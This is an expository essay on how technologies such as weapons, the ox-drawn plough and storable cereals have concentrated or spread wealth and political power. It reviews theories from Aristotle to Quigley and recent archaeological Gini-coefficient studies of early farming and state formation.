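# Technology and Inequality in History: When New Tools Concentrate Power and When They Spread It

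## How technology can change who holds power

New tools in farming, industry and war have altered the balance of power between a few people and everyone else. The oldest version of this argument concerns weapons. In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), the American historian Carroll Quigley compared the weapons of 1100 with those of 1880. Around 1100, the best weapons in Europe were the mounted knight and the castle. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and using them well took years of training. Around 1880, the best weapons anywhere were probably the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver, which an ordinary American could buy for little more than a hundred dollars and learn to use in days or weeks. A government whose citizens own guns as good as its own can't force them to obey as easily as a lord with a castle could force his neighbours.

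Historians disagree about how much of political history this contrast explains. The question has come back because artificial intelligence may take over much of the work and fighting that rulers have needed large numbers of people to do.

### Wealth, power and equality

Inequality of wealth concerns who owns land, animals, houses and money, while inequality of political power concerns who can make others obey. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Hariri and Wingender add that B is presumably more likely to do it if A has a gun. Wealth and power can change independently. According to *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008), Germany developed a welfare state at a time when it did not democratise,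 so income shifted towards the poor without a change in who held power.

The usual measure of wealth inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one holder has everything. If the richest tenth of households own 60 per cent of all wealth, and holdings are equal within the rich group and within the poor one, the Gini is 0.60 minus 0.10, or 0.50. Archaeologists apply the same measure to the sizes of ancient houses, and early farming villages were relatively equal by this measure, according to Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality’s deep roots in human prehistory* (2025). House sizes are narrow evidence, since they don't record debts or herds. A critical essay, *The mismeasure of human history*, also points out that such figures rest only on house foundations and grave goods durable enough to survive.

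Political power has no equally simple measure. Historians look at who may hold office, carry arms or vote. The franchise is the right to vote, and also the set of people who have it. A caste-like order is the most unequal extreme: birth fixes who may bear arms, own land or rule, and law or force keeps the groups apart. The term can also describe societies outside India.

Calling a society "egalitarian" requires saying among whom. Classical Athens was egalitarian among adult male citizens, a group that excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners. The America that Quigley described had a similar gap. He counted even "votes for women" among the effects of cheap handguns, but a woman could buy a Winchester in 1880, and the Constitution did not protect her right to vote until 1920. His argument does not easily explain the forty-year delay.

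### Four channels

A technology shifts power most directly when it changes who can fight effectively. This depends on training and organisation as well as price, because a spear is cheap but spearmen are of little use if they can't hold their line. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the field's standard measure, the military participation ratio, which is the share of a population that serves as fighters.

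In production, power depends on which input is scarce. Farming is labour-limited when extra workers would raise output most, and land-limited when extra land and animals would. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, the ox-drawn plough moved farming from being labour-limited towards being land-limited. Where labour is scarce, a worker may have a good outside option, meaning what he could get by leaving his present master or employer, and he can ask for more. But a landlord who is short of workers also has a stronger motive to stop them leaving. The same scarcity that raises wages in some places can therefore lead in others to labour coercion, which is getting work by force or the threat of it, as in slavery and serfdom.

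A ruler must also be able to take what people produce. Appropriability is how easily he can see, measure, store and take it. A crop that ripens all at once and keeps in a barn is easier to tax than food that people dig up as they need it. Weapons also matter. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises the political scientist Carles Boix's theory that monarchies tend to rise where military technology favours looters, such as those who use horses.

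Finally, a technology can change how much the powerful need the cooperation of many people. A group's bargaining power is what it can extract because others need its work, taxes or soldiers, or fear its revolt. Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) describes a study of past societies, which found that rulers with a narrow revenue base owed their subjects little, while a broad base tended to go with representative government. Quigley, however, observed that peasants supported European states economically down to the nineteenth century but had almost no political role except in the few periods when they also had military importance. He concluded that economic necessity is weak compared with force.

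The two positions differ less than they seem to, because being needed helps a group only if it can withhold what the ruler needs. Peasants cannot withhold much if armed men can reach and punish them. Quigley himself described defensive strength as the ability to say "No" to an order and to sustain that refusal.

One invention can shift power through several channels at once, and in opposite directions. Gunpowder is the standard example. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, recounts how cannon strengthened rulers against the nobility. Muskets took little training and worked best in volleys, so rulers also had to raise large armies, and they granted rights and representation to pay for them.

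### The weapons argument from Aristotle to Quigley

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Politics* matched kinds of military force with kinds of government. Country suited to cavalry is likely to get a strong oligarchy, because the inhabitants depend on horsemen for their safety and only the rich can keep horses. Country suited to heavy infantry gets a second form of oligarchy, because that service also suits the rich better than the poor. Aristotle called light troops and navies "wholly democratic". In civil conflicts, the lightly armed poor have an advantage over cavalry and heavy infantry, so an oligarchy that recruits light troops from the lower classes "raises a power against itself". He advised oligarchs to train their own young sons as light troops and to give the people some share of the government.

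Aristotle also wrote in the same work that the early Greek states that followed the kings depended on horsemen, because nobody yet understood infantry tactics and heavy foot soldiers were useless without discipline. Knowing how to fight in formation therefore mattered as much as owning the armour, a point that later versions of his argument often omit.

George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, turned the observation into a general rule in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. He wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He had "no doubt" that exceptions could be found. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he added, but only "so long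 as there is no answer to it". That condition matters a good deal, because rifles were as cheap in 1940 as they had been in 1880, but they now had to face tanks.

Orwell considered two balances of power, between citizen and state and between weak countries and industrial ones. Rifles were easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to make its few owners equal to one another while depriving "exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged everyone into barbarism. Quigley was more hopeful about cheap arms. In a 1961 passage reprinted by Independent Institute (1983), he placed his hope for a revival of democracy in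 new weapons cheap and easy enough to make guerrillas effective again.

Andreski's *Military Organization and Society* (1954) shifted attention from the price of the weapon to the number of people who serve. In passages quoted in History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argues that military organisation shapes a society mainly by settling the distribution of "naked power", the ability to use violence. In his view, economic power is real but derivative. Only the power to compel by violence cannot be reduced to something else, so those who wield it almost always form the top stratum. They need not be generals, and can be an aristocracy or a business class that raises the money for an army and directs it. His theory implies that inequality should fall when a larger share of the population serves and rise when the share shrinks. He also considered other causes, such as how soldiers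 get their equipment and pay, and how easily the armed can suppress everyone else.

Quigley distinguished "amateur" weapons from "specialist" ones. An amateur weapon is cheap enough for an ordinary man to buy with no more than a year's savings, and easy enough for him to learn to use well in weeks or months. A specialist weapon is expensive and difficult to use. Amateur weapons make men roughly equal in power, so a minority cannot easily force its rule on the rest, whereas specialist weapons let a small group command a large one. Quigley also listed organisation, morale, communications and transport as factors alongside weapons.

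He then laid the two kinds of weapon against forms of government in a long chronology, and here the argument loosens:

| Dominant weapons | Government |
|---|---|
| Specialist, 3000–600 BC | Authoritarian, 2500–500 BC |
| Amateur, 600–400 BC | Democratic, 500–350 BC |
| Specialist, 400 BC–AD 1780 | Authoritarian, 350 BC–AD 1830 |
| Amateur, 1780–1917 | Democratic, 1830–1934 |
| Specialist, from 1917 | Authoritarian, from 1934 |

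At the start of each period, government lags behind weapons by between 17 and 500 years, a range so wide that a great many sequences would fit. The last row also fits poorly with events. France and Italy introduced universal suffrage in 1946 and Belgium in 1948, well into what Quigley classed as an authoritarian age.

Quigley counted the hoplite, the armoured spearman of the Greek cities, as an amateur and his age as democratic, whereas Aristotle associated heavy infantry with oligarchy. Both may be right, since armour that a substantial minority of men can afford spreads power more widely than chariots do, but less widely than a fleet in which every poor man can row.

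### Revolt and recruitment

Writers on weapons often merge the claim that armed people can revolt with the claim that rulers who need soldiers must offer them something, but the two claims need separate evidence.

The claim about revolt depends on what people can get and use against their government. It can hold even if rebels usually lose, because a ruler who expects a hard fight has a reason not to provoke one. Hodgkins argues in *‘Arrayed as if for War’* that English rebels between 1381 and 1554 had access to effective weapons, training and leadership, and that government forces met stiff resistance when they put risings down. In the best-known formal version of the claim, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, an elite threatened with revolution hands over political power because the poor would not trust a promise of future payments.

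A foreign enemy can also lead an elite to share power, because the elite needs soldiers. Max Weber thought that democratisation had a "purely military" basis everywhere, because communities needed the cooperation of the non-aristocratic masses and therefore armed them. Ticchi and Vindigni, who quote him, modelled this idea. In their model, an elite can win a war only if enough of its conscripts fight hard. Fighting hard is dangerous and difficult for others to observe, so a soldier will do it only if he gains something from victory. The elite can promise him a share of the country's income, but he knows it will be tempted to keep the money once peace returns. Giving the poor majority the vote solves this problem, because they then control taxation and do not have to rely on the elite's promise.

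The model's least obvious result is that democracy is most likely when the elite would lose a moderate amount in a defeat. If it would lose little, it concedes nothing. If it would lose a great deal, breaking a promise to the soldiers becomes so dangerous that they can believe an offer of money, and the elite keeps political office to itself. Ticchi and Vindigni limit the argument to mass armies, because a ruler with a professional force does not face this problem.

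If revolt drives reform, concessions should follow unrest, and civilians' weapons should matter. If military recruitment drives it, concessions should cluster around wars, even in countries where civilians own no guns. The rewards of military service also differ from place to place. The political sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn its gains from service into civilian rights "convertibility", and argues that it varies with how militarised the society is.

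A single change in weapons can weaken both mechanisms. Hariri and Wingender argue that tanks and aircraft give a government less to fear from its subjects, because a small loyal force can hold off a crowd. They argue that the government also needs less from its subjects, because these weapons make the mass army obsolete.

### Institutions, and the trouble with correlation

The main rival view is that institutions and political struggle determine what any technology does to a society. In Popular Science's *Inequality isn’t inevitable, according to ‘unprecedented’ archeology study*, the archaeologist Gary Feinman rejects the idea that particular economic, demographic or technological conditions make great disparities of wealth inevitable. He says people can level them off through their decisions and institutions. The study that the Independent Media Institute describes also supports this view,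 finding that societies that resisted autocracy even as they grew large often had bureaucracies that valued competence over personal loyalty.

This view seems plainly right when set against Orwell's strongest wording, that some weapons are "inherently democratic". American revolutionaries and Virginia's slave patrols both carried flintlock muskets. But a more modest claim still holds: a new tool changes how hard it is to coerce people, refuse an order or do without someone's help, and institutions then affect who benefits.

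Politics may determine which weapons a country adopts, so finding cheap weapons and broad government together would not show which side is right. The longbow, which Orwell had on his democratic list, is a good example. It was cheap, easy to make and better than the crossbow, yet only England made it a mainstay of its army. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, attribute this to kings' fear of rebellion. A ruler who adopted the longbow had to train many of his subjects to use it, and a rebellious noble could then lead them against him. England was stable enough to take the risk, while unstable France and Scotland kept to the crossbow. If that is correct, England's political stability came before its adoption of the longbow and made it possible. On this account, the danger came from ambitious nobles leading commoners, whereas Orwell thought simple weapons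 empowered the weak themselves. Rulers reject other inventions too. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011), in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption*, model rulers who may reject a productive technology when it would undermine those who lend them legitimacy.

A third factor, the land, may also explain both the weapon and the regime. Aristotle's sentence begins with country suited to cavalry. Good pasture feeds horses and may also support great estates, so it could produce both cavalry and oligarchy without either causing the other. Quigley noticed that cavalry flourished in grasslands and valleys, while infantry held on in mountains and forests, which were generally poorer. His chronology covers only a handful of periods, mostly from the West, so we cannot use it to separate the effect of cavalry from the effect of the land.

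A better test would compare the same places before and after a weapon arrived, holding constant how easily rulers could tax the harvest. Such evidence is recent and scarce, but Castañeda Garza (2026) attempts this kind of test of Andreski's theory in *When technology levels*, using the spread of iron.

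## Early farming and the ox-drawn plough

People in western Eurasia farmed for at least four thousand years before large differences in wealth became lasting. To explain the delay, Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, gathered 185 estimates of the Gini coefficient for Europe, Mesopotamia and the lands around the Mediterranean, from the Ice Age to the Roman Empire. The estimates are based on house sizes, storage space, land and grave goods. A few early communities became very unequal, but seldom for long. From about five thousand years ago, high inequality persisted even when the families at the top changed.

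Early farming probably yielded no more food per hour of work than foraging did, and the first farmers tended to be smaller and less healthy than the foragers they replaced. These findings do not fit well with an older explanation of inequality, dating back to Friedrich Engels and the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan, in which farming produced a surplus and an elite took it. It is also unclear whether inequality rose when farming began. The mean Gini is 0.355 for early farmers who used hoes and 0.307 for hunter-gatherers, but only four hunter-gatherer communities left usable remains, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

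### How early villages stayed fairly equal

Bowles and Fochesato think that people prevented their neighbours from getting rich. Much of their evidence comes from Çatalhöyük, a large farming village in Anatolia founded just before 7000 BC. Families there kept grain in private bins deep inside their houses, but they seem to have shared the meat of large animals at feasts. About 30 per cent of households had a large millstone, which could have lasted a century or more. When a family gave up a house, somebody deliberately smashed the millstone before it had worn down, so no child could inherit it. The motive is uncertain, since a ritual for closing a house would leave the same fragments.

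These customs did not keep everyone equal. The Gini for house sizes at Çatalhöyük rose from 0.206 in 6650 BC to an average of 0.499 between 6475 and 6150 BC. An elaborate house that held two-thirds of the village's large millstones burned down with its tools and stores still inside, perhaps by accident or perhaps because the neighbours set fire to it. The population later shrank, and eventually everyone left. There was plenty of empty land nearby, so a poor family could move there and did not need to work for a rich one.

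Elsewhere, a few people grew rich because they happened to live where they could control something scarce. At Provadia, near the Black Sea, villagers boiled brine into salt ingots and traded them across the Balkans until the springs dried up shortly before 4000 BC. At Ban Non Wat in Thailand, families who controlled a bronze trade route buried their dead with great wealth for about eight generations, until bronze became common.

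Bowles and Fochesato also used a computer simulation to test whether resistance could produce such a pattern. People in the simulation live in groups of twenty and behave in one of three ways. Grabbers demand all the food, sharers split theirs but give way to grabbers, and "civics" share with those who share but join forces against grabbers. Over nine thousand simulated years, one typical group stayed fairly equal most of the time, but its Gini rose above 0.5 three times. The simulation only makes the explanation plausible, because other causes could produce the same pattern.

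### What an ox team changes

A household with hoes can farm only as much land as its members can dig and weed. If there is unused land nearby, another worker is worth more to it than another field. With a plough and two oxen, the same household can prepare between two and fifteen times as much land, depending on conditions. But the animals need long training, and in early Mesopotamia a team ate as much barley as farmers set aside for the next year's seed. Historical figures from the Mediterranean suggest that a team is not worth keeping on less than about five hectares. These requirements meant that only households that were already somewhat better off could start ploughing with oxen.

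A household with oxen could get more out of a neighbour's field than the neighbour could with a hoe. The two could therefore make a deal without force, and the neighbour might become a tenant or a hired hand. Ploughs do not speed up the harvest, so the owner of the oxen needed many workers for a few weeks and hardly any for the rest of the year. As other well-off families acquired oxen, land within walking distance of the village ran short. A poor family could still hoe a distant plot, but that was a worse alternative to working for someone else than a nearby plot had been. Bowles, in the Santa Fe Institute article, compares the ox and plough to a "Neolithic robot" that displaced labour and enriched its owners.

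Bowles and Fochesato acknowledge that this account is conjecture. Nobody has excavated a village that went through all the steps, and the record at Çatalhöyük ends with people leaving. But they can compare sites. Excluding societies with early states, the mean Gini was 0.355 at 90 labour-limited sites and 0.577 at 16 land-limited ones. The gap is smaller, 0.341 against 0.473, among sites dated between 5100 and 3900 BC, so a general rise in inequality over time cannot fully explain the difference.

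Sixteen sites is a small sample, however, and some of them had nothing to do with ploughs. The earliest land-limited sites, in what is now Bulgaria, were classified that way because people there depended on copper or salt. The individual figures are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a Gini based on archaeological remains is 0.377 wide on average, which is more than the difference between the two groups. The averages can still be informative, but the figure for a single village is weak evidence.

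### How wealth passes from parents to children

A lucky harvest can make one family richer than another for a few years. For the difference to last, the family has to pass its advantage on. Bowles and Fochesato describe this with a simple model in which a household's wealth depends on its parents' wealth, on the average wealth of the community and on luck:

child's log wealth = β × parents' log wealth + (1 − β) × average log wealth + shock

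The model uses logarithms so that a doubling of wealth counts the same for a poor family as for a rich one. β measures how strongly wealth passes from parent to child. If β is 0, parents' wealth has no effect on their children's wealth, and if it is close to 1, children keep almost all of their parents' advantage or disadvantage. The shock stands for luck, such as a good harvest, a theft or the death of an ox.

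If V is the variance of log wealth, a standard measure of how spread out it is, then differences between parents contribute β² × V to the next generation. Luck adds new differences, with variance S. Inequality stops changing when what is inherited and what is new add up to the old total:

V = β²V + S, and therefore V = S / (1 − β²)

Across the small-scale societies in which anthropologists have compared the wealth of parents and children, the mean estimate of β is 0.476. At that value, long-run inequality is about 1.29 times what luck alone would produce (1 / (1 − 0.476²)). If β were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the multiplier would be about 2.78, more than twice as large. If a family has twice the typical wealth, its grandchildren will on average be 17 per cent richer than is typical with a β of 0.476, and 56 per cent richer with a β of 0.8.

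In the model, village customs such as breaking millstones or burying valuables with the dead lower β. Leaving property to a wider kin group also lowers it. In more than two-thirds of 83 hoe-farming societies that anthropologists have described, children did not inherit from their own parents. Sharing food reduces the shocks. In five such populations, people outside the immediate family ate more than a third of what a family produced.

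Land and oxen are easier to hand down than strength or skill. The mean β for material wealth is 0.089 among hoe farmers and 0.605 among plough farmers and herders, which gives multipliers of about 1.01 and 1.58. This difference is large but does not explain the whole gap in inequality between the two kinds of farming. Bowles and Fochesato attribute about 35 per cent of the gap to stronger inheritance, 52 per cent to larger shocks and the rest to the combination of the two. They suggest that shocks grew because plough farmers depended on fewer kinds of food, lived closer together with their animals, and shared less. All of this assumes that prehistoric farmers resembled recent ones, and the figure for hoe farmers comes from just three populations.

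### Why the gap did not close again

Rich plough farmers still had armed neighbours who might challenge their wealth. Bowles and Fochesato argue that this wealth lasted because rulers began to concentrate force, which made the barns, herds and houses of the rich safer from attack. The mean Gini was 0.706 in what they call archaic proto-states, where rulers governed through kin and great households and did not yet have a monopoly of force. It was higher still in the Roman Empire, where slaves did much of the work. Slavery made workers property, so an owner could accumulate them and leave them to his children, as he could with land.

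In this account wealth became unequal before political power did. Bowles and Fochesato quote the archaeologist Peter Bogucki, who found that cattle teams brought prestige in Europe around the middle of the fourth millennium BC but saw no sign that their owners held power beyond "factions and hamlet organization". The plough may have made some families rich without giving them power over the others. Bowles and Fochesato suspect that the new inequality would have faded, as inequality had at Provadia, if states had not protected it.

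They cannot test this directly because all the proto-states in their data were land-limited, with no labour-limited ones for comparison. The villages without states also differed in more than their farming. Those with scarce land probably had more private storage and firmer claims to fields, so some of the difference between 0.355 and 0.577 may come from their customs and property rules.

### Measuring inequality by house size

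In 2025 a large group of archaeologists published tests of these ideas using a much larger body of evidence, the Global Dynamics of Inequality database, which covers about 47,000 dwellings at more than 1,100 sites over more than ten thousand years. According to *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, about 22 collaborators agreed on common rules, and experts on each region decided which excavations were good enough to use. For every site with at least five houses in use at about the same time, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient from the floor areas.

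Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, examined what floor area measures. In pre-industrial settlements, total floor area grows a little faster than the number of houses, nearly as fast as incomes grow with city size. Storage takes up a smaller share of bigger houses, which suggests that richer families turned their surplus into coins, valuables or favours owed to them. Ortman and colleagues conclude that house size follows income fairly well before industrialisation but gives only a minimum estimate of wealth, because a rich family might own several houses and excavators usually can't tell an owner from a tenant. A great house full of servants also looks like one large, prosperous household.

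At some sites, house size may not be a usable measure of inequality. *But some were more equal than others*, a study of inequality at Çatalhöyük, left building size out of its comparisons of houses because it was hard to interpret and might not have closely followed social and economic differences. Part of Olynthos in Greece followed a grid plan, and the town's Gini of only 0.18 may reflect its planners' decisions more than what its residents owned. Inequality also depends on whom one compares. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* therefore measures differences between settlements as well as within them, since a separate Gini for each site would not show that one village was richer than the next.

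House size is an even weaker guide to power. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, describe the "big men" of New Guinea, who gained influence by giving away pigs and shell valuables. Much wealth passed through their hands, but they kept little of it, and their houses were not noticeably larger than other people's. If early farming villages had leaders of this kind, we could not identify them from the size of their houses.

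### Scarce land and unequal houses

Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, used the database to compare labour-limited and land-limited sites around the world. The average Gini was 0.239 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at 442 land-limited ones. Both figures are lower than those of Bowles and Fochesato, who included other kinds of wealth and adjusted their estimates for people who owned nothing.

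Many of the land-limited sites had no ploughs, including 154 in Mexico and Central America, where people had no animals to pull them. Farmers there made land more productive by terracing hillsides and by draining or irrigating fields, which took a great deal of human labour. Bogaard and colleagues therefore support the claim that scarce land goes with inequality, but show that both could also arise without the plough. They also found that these systems in the Americas did not last as well as systems with draught animals in Eurasia.

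Comparing the global averages partly means comparing different continents. North America supplied 276 labour-limited sites and two land-limited ones, while Mexico and Central America supplied one labour-limited site. Europe has nearly equal numbers of each, and the gap there is smaller, at 0.237 against 0.349. Bogaard and colleagues also kept sites that belonged to states and empires, including Roman towns such as Cirencester, so their gap includes any effect states had on inequality.

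The categories are also somewhat circular. Bogaard and colleagues count forced labour as a form of material wealth, like land, so an economy built on slaves is land-limited by definition. In Mesopotamia, one sign of a land-limited economy is a written record of rich households lending oxen to sharecroppers. Such evidence is reasonable for describing how people farmed, but it already includes the inequality that the comparison is supposed to find.

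Some large cities did not fit the pattern. Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley and Athens were all land-limited but had Ginis below 0.40. Bogaard and colleagues link these cases to collective government, in which many people had a say in decisions.

Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, asked when inequality rose. They dated each site by how long it came after farming had become common in its region:

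| Years after cultivation became common | Sites | Mean Gini | Largest regional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 121 | 0.22 | Great Plains (32) |
| 0–1,500 | 367 | 0.25 | East Asia (118) |
| 1,500–3,000 | 335 | 0.33 | Central Mexico (107) |
| 3,000–4,500 | 241 | 0.34 | Britain (157) |
| Over 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 | Western Asia and Cyprus (52) |

Inequality hardly changed for more than a millennium after farming took hold, then rose. The size of the rise is uncertain because each row draws on different parts of the world, and the researchers used the sites they could get data for. The lag is shorter than the four thousand years in Bowles and Fochesato. Kohler and colleagues start counting when farming became common in a region and look for a rise in average inequality, while Bowles and Fochesato looked for the point at which high inequality became permanent.

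Kohler and colleagues found that inequality was associated with scarce land and with a settlement's rank. Small places outside any hierarchy of villages, towns and capitals kept a Gini of about 0.25 long after their people took up farming. The largest settlements typically had Ginis about 0.10 higher than the smallest. One reason they suggest is that people who moved to a bigger place left behind the neighbours who had expected them to share. If so, population growth could have weakened customs of sharing even without ploughs.

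### Two studies that found little change

Kerig and colleagues used the same database but compared each region with its own past. They looked at Ginis in the 2,000 years before and after three innovations became common: growing crops, keeping herds and using animals to pull ploughs or loads. They found no reliable change in inequality after any of them. All of their 90 per cent credible intervals, the ranges in which the true effect probably lies, included zero. The weak trends they did see were upwards after crops but mostly downwards after herding and animal traction.

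An interval that includes zero can mean that there was no effect or that there were too few sites to detect one. In the Andes the intervals were wide, so we can conclude little from them. In western Asia and Cyprus they were narrow and close to zero, which is better evidence that there was little or no effect. Kerig and colleagues also looked for a date when the trend in inequality changed, but none stood out in western Asia. In Europe a change was somewhat more likely between 4600 and 3300 BC, a period that includes one of the dates they give for the spread of ploughing there, but the match was not clear. They suggest that ploughs could even have made farms more equal, because where land was plentiful, a farm's size depended on its ox team, and most farms had about the same number of oxen.

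*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) covers a large region in and around modern Hungary, from its first farmers in about 6000 BC to the end of the Bronze Age. The mean Gini for houses was 0.210 at the earlier sites and 0.202 at the later ones. Inequality in grave goods also barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75, although Bronze Age cemeteries varied much more from one to another. Duffy and colleagues argue that people repeatedly stopped inequality from building up by burying valuables with the dead, putting spare labour into huge communal ditches, and breaking up large villages by moving away.

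The evidence from later periods is thin. Duffy and colleagues could calculate house Ginis for 57 sites from before the Bronze Age but only 11 from the Bronze Age, and people left few traces of houses for a long period after 3800 BC. Late Bronze Age people built earthwork enclosures up to six kilometres across, but archaeologists have found hardly any recognisable houses from that time. If there was a ruling class by then, as some researchers believe, its homes are mostly missing from the sample. Ploughs may also have reached the region as early as the fifth millennium BC, so the earlier and later sites do not divide neatly into farming without ploughs and farming with them.

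### How much the studies really disagree

The studies of early farming agree, and they suggest that farming by itself did not soon make people unequal. Kerig and colleagues looked no further than 2,000 years after crops became common, and Kohler and colleagues found little change in inequality for most of that time. The two teams overlap and used the same houses, so their results are not independent, but Bowles and Fochesato reached a similar conclusion from several other kinds of evidence.

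The disagreement over ploughs is more serious. Kerig and colleagues date the spread of animal traction in western Asia to about 3500 BC, so their comparison runs to about 1500 BC. That covers much of the period when Bowles and Fochesato believe inequality rose permanently, so the different time windows can't explain why one team finds a large rise and the other finds almost none.

Some of the conflict comes from what each team compared. Bowles and Fochesato sorted sites by whether land was scarce, while Kerig and colleagues sorted them by whether animal traction had become common. These conditions do not always occur together, because using oxen does not itself make land scarce. Bogaard and colleagues point out that farmers in Europe and western Asia were already using cattle to pull loads and ploughs in the Neolithic, sometimes on small, carefully tended plots. Kerig and colleagues saw no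 sign that land was short in the first two thousand years of farming, and under those conditions Bowles and Fochesato would not expect ploughs to increase inequality much either.

Kohler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of draught animals from other influences and got mixed results. Animal traction was associated with more inequality in the first 1,500 years of farming and, weakly, in Asia and in Europe, but with slightly less in the world as a whole. These estimates hold land scarcity constant, so they would miss any inequality that ploughs caused by making land scarce. A weak result is therefore little evidence against Bowles and Fochesato. Castañeda Garza's study of iron also found no clear effect of ploughs.

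The evidence that scarce land increased inequality is much stronger than the evidence that the plough did. In many parts of the world, including places where nobody ploughed, house sizes were more unequal where land was scarce, although states and cities account for an unknown part of that pattern. The plough probably widened differences in wealth where land was already running short and owners could defend what they had. To test this, archaeologists would need evidence from a long sequence of villages in one region, including dates for the ploughs and the sizes of fields and houses, which they don't yet have for any region.

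## Grain stores, citadels and the first states

In Bowles and Fochesato's account, rich plough farmers stayed rich because early rulers protected their barns and herds. This does not explain how a few people first came to rule thousands of farmers. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that rulers arose where farmers depended on food that someone else could easily seize, store and carry away, mostly cereals such as wheat, barley, rice and maize. In their view, this appropriability mattered rather than the size of the harvest. They therefore dispute the usual explanation, the surplus theory that Engels shared with Adam Smith, in which spare food fed rulers, soldiers and officials.

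### Why more food need not produce a ruler

Growing more food may simply lead to more people. In the highlands of New Guinea, people had farmed bananas, taro and yams for thousands of years when the sweet potato arrived in the seventeenth century. Harvests rose, the population grew, and people slaughtered more pigs at their feasts. But the highlanders still lived in small groups that were often at war, and nobody gained control over a large territory.

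Mayshar and colleagues also argue that a ruler can start collecting taxes where there is no surplus at all. Suppose that 1,000 farmers grow 1,000 rations of grain, exactly what they need to live, and a tax collector starts taking a fifth of every harvest. Some farmers starve or have fewer children. The rest have more land each, so each of them grows more. The population stops falling when a farmer's harvest after tax is again enough to live on:

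(1 − tax rate) × harvest per farmer = 1 ration

With a tax of one-fifth, each farmer has to grow 1.25 rations to keep one. If total output rises with the square root of the number of farmers, an assumption chosen only for illustration, 640 farmers remain and grow 800 rations. In this example, the tax creates a surplus that feeds 160 people who do not farm.

Such a tax is much easier to collect on stored grain than on roots and tubers. Cassava, a tropical root, rots soon after harvest, and roots and tubers are about 70 per cent water, which makes them heavy to transport. Even crops that keep well are easier to tax if they ripen together. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) points out that officials can then tax a region in one visit, but have to keep coming back if neighbouring districts harvest at different times.

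Farmers can use the same differences to protect themselves. In Malawi, many women, especially single women, prefer to grow bitter, toxic varieties of cassava. These take much more work to prepare, but thieves are less likely to steal them.

### Testing cereals against roots and tubers

Mayshar and colleagues first tested their theory on the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies, most of them described as they were in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The atlas assigns each society one of five levels of political hierarchy, from communities with no authority above them to large states. Societies that relied mainly on cereals averaged 0.70 levels higher than the others.

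This comparison cannot show whether cereals or hierarchy came first, because a state may have made its subjects grow cereals. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used climate data to estimate how many more calories per hectare cereals could produce than roots or tubers in each place without irrigation. They used this advantage, which rulers could not change, to predict which crop people grew, and then compared hierarchy with the prediction. The method works only if the advantage affects politics only through the choice of crop. By this estimate, growing cereals raised a society's hierarchy by slightly more than one level, roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. After accounting for cereals, they found no clear effect of land productivity on hierarchy.

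Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) checked these results in a replication also called *The Origin of the State*. They reproduced the main estimates almost exactly, then tried other reasonable analyses. The original estimate, with continent and land productivity held constant, was 1.06 levels. It fell to 0.63 when they limited the influence of the 3 per cent of societies where cereals had the greatest natural advantage, and to 0.42 when they instead added broad climate zones to the original controls. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Among societies that grew cereals or tubers, those that depended more on farming tended to have more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew.

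This is the most serious objection to the cereal theory. One likely reason for the unstable results is that land where cereals do much better than tubers is usually good farmland overall. The correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate. But the replication does not establish that surplus was the real cause, and Cook and colleagues re-examined only the results from the Atlas.

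Mayshar and colleagues also divided the Old World into squares of one degree of latitude by one of longitude and looked for cities founded before AD 400. Of the squares where wild relatives of cereals grew but wild relatives of roots and tubers did not, 21 per cent had a city. Only 1.3 per cent of the other squares, which include those where both kinds of plant grew wild, had one. This fits the idea that farmers who had an alternative avoided crops that were easy to take.

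They also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Across the territories of 151 modern countries, political hierarchy rose more where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, with no sign of this difference before 1500. The timing is a problem because most of the change came in the sixteenth century, while they date the adoption of American crops by farmers in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. European conquest also brought new crops and new governments to the Americas at the same time. Excluding colonies reduces the effect by about a third.

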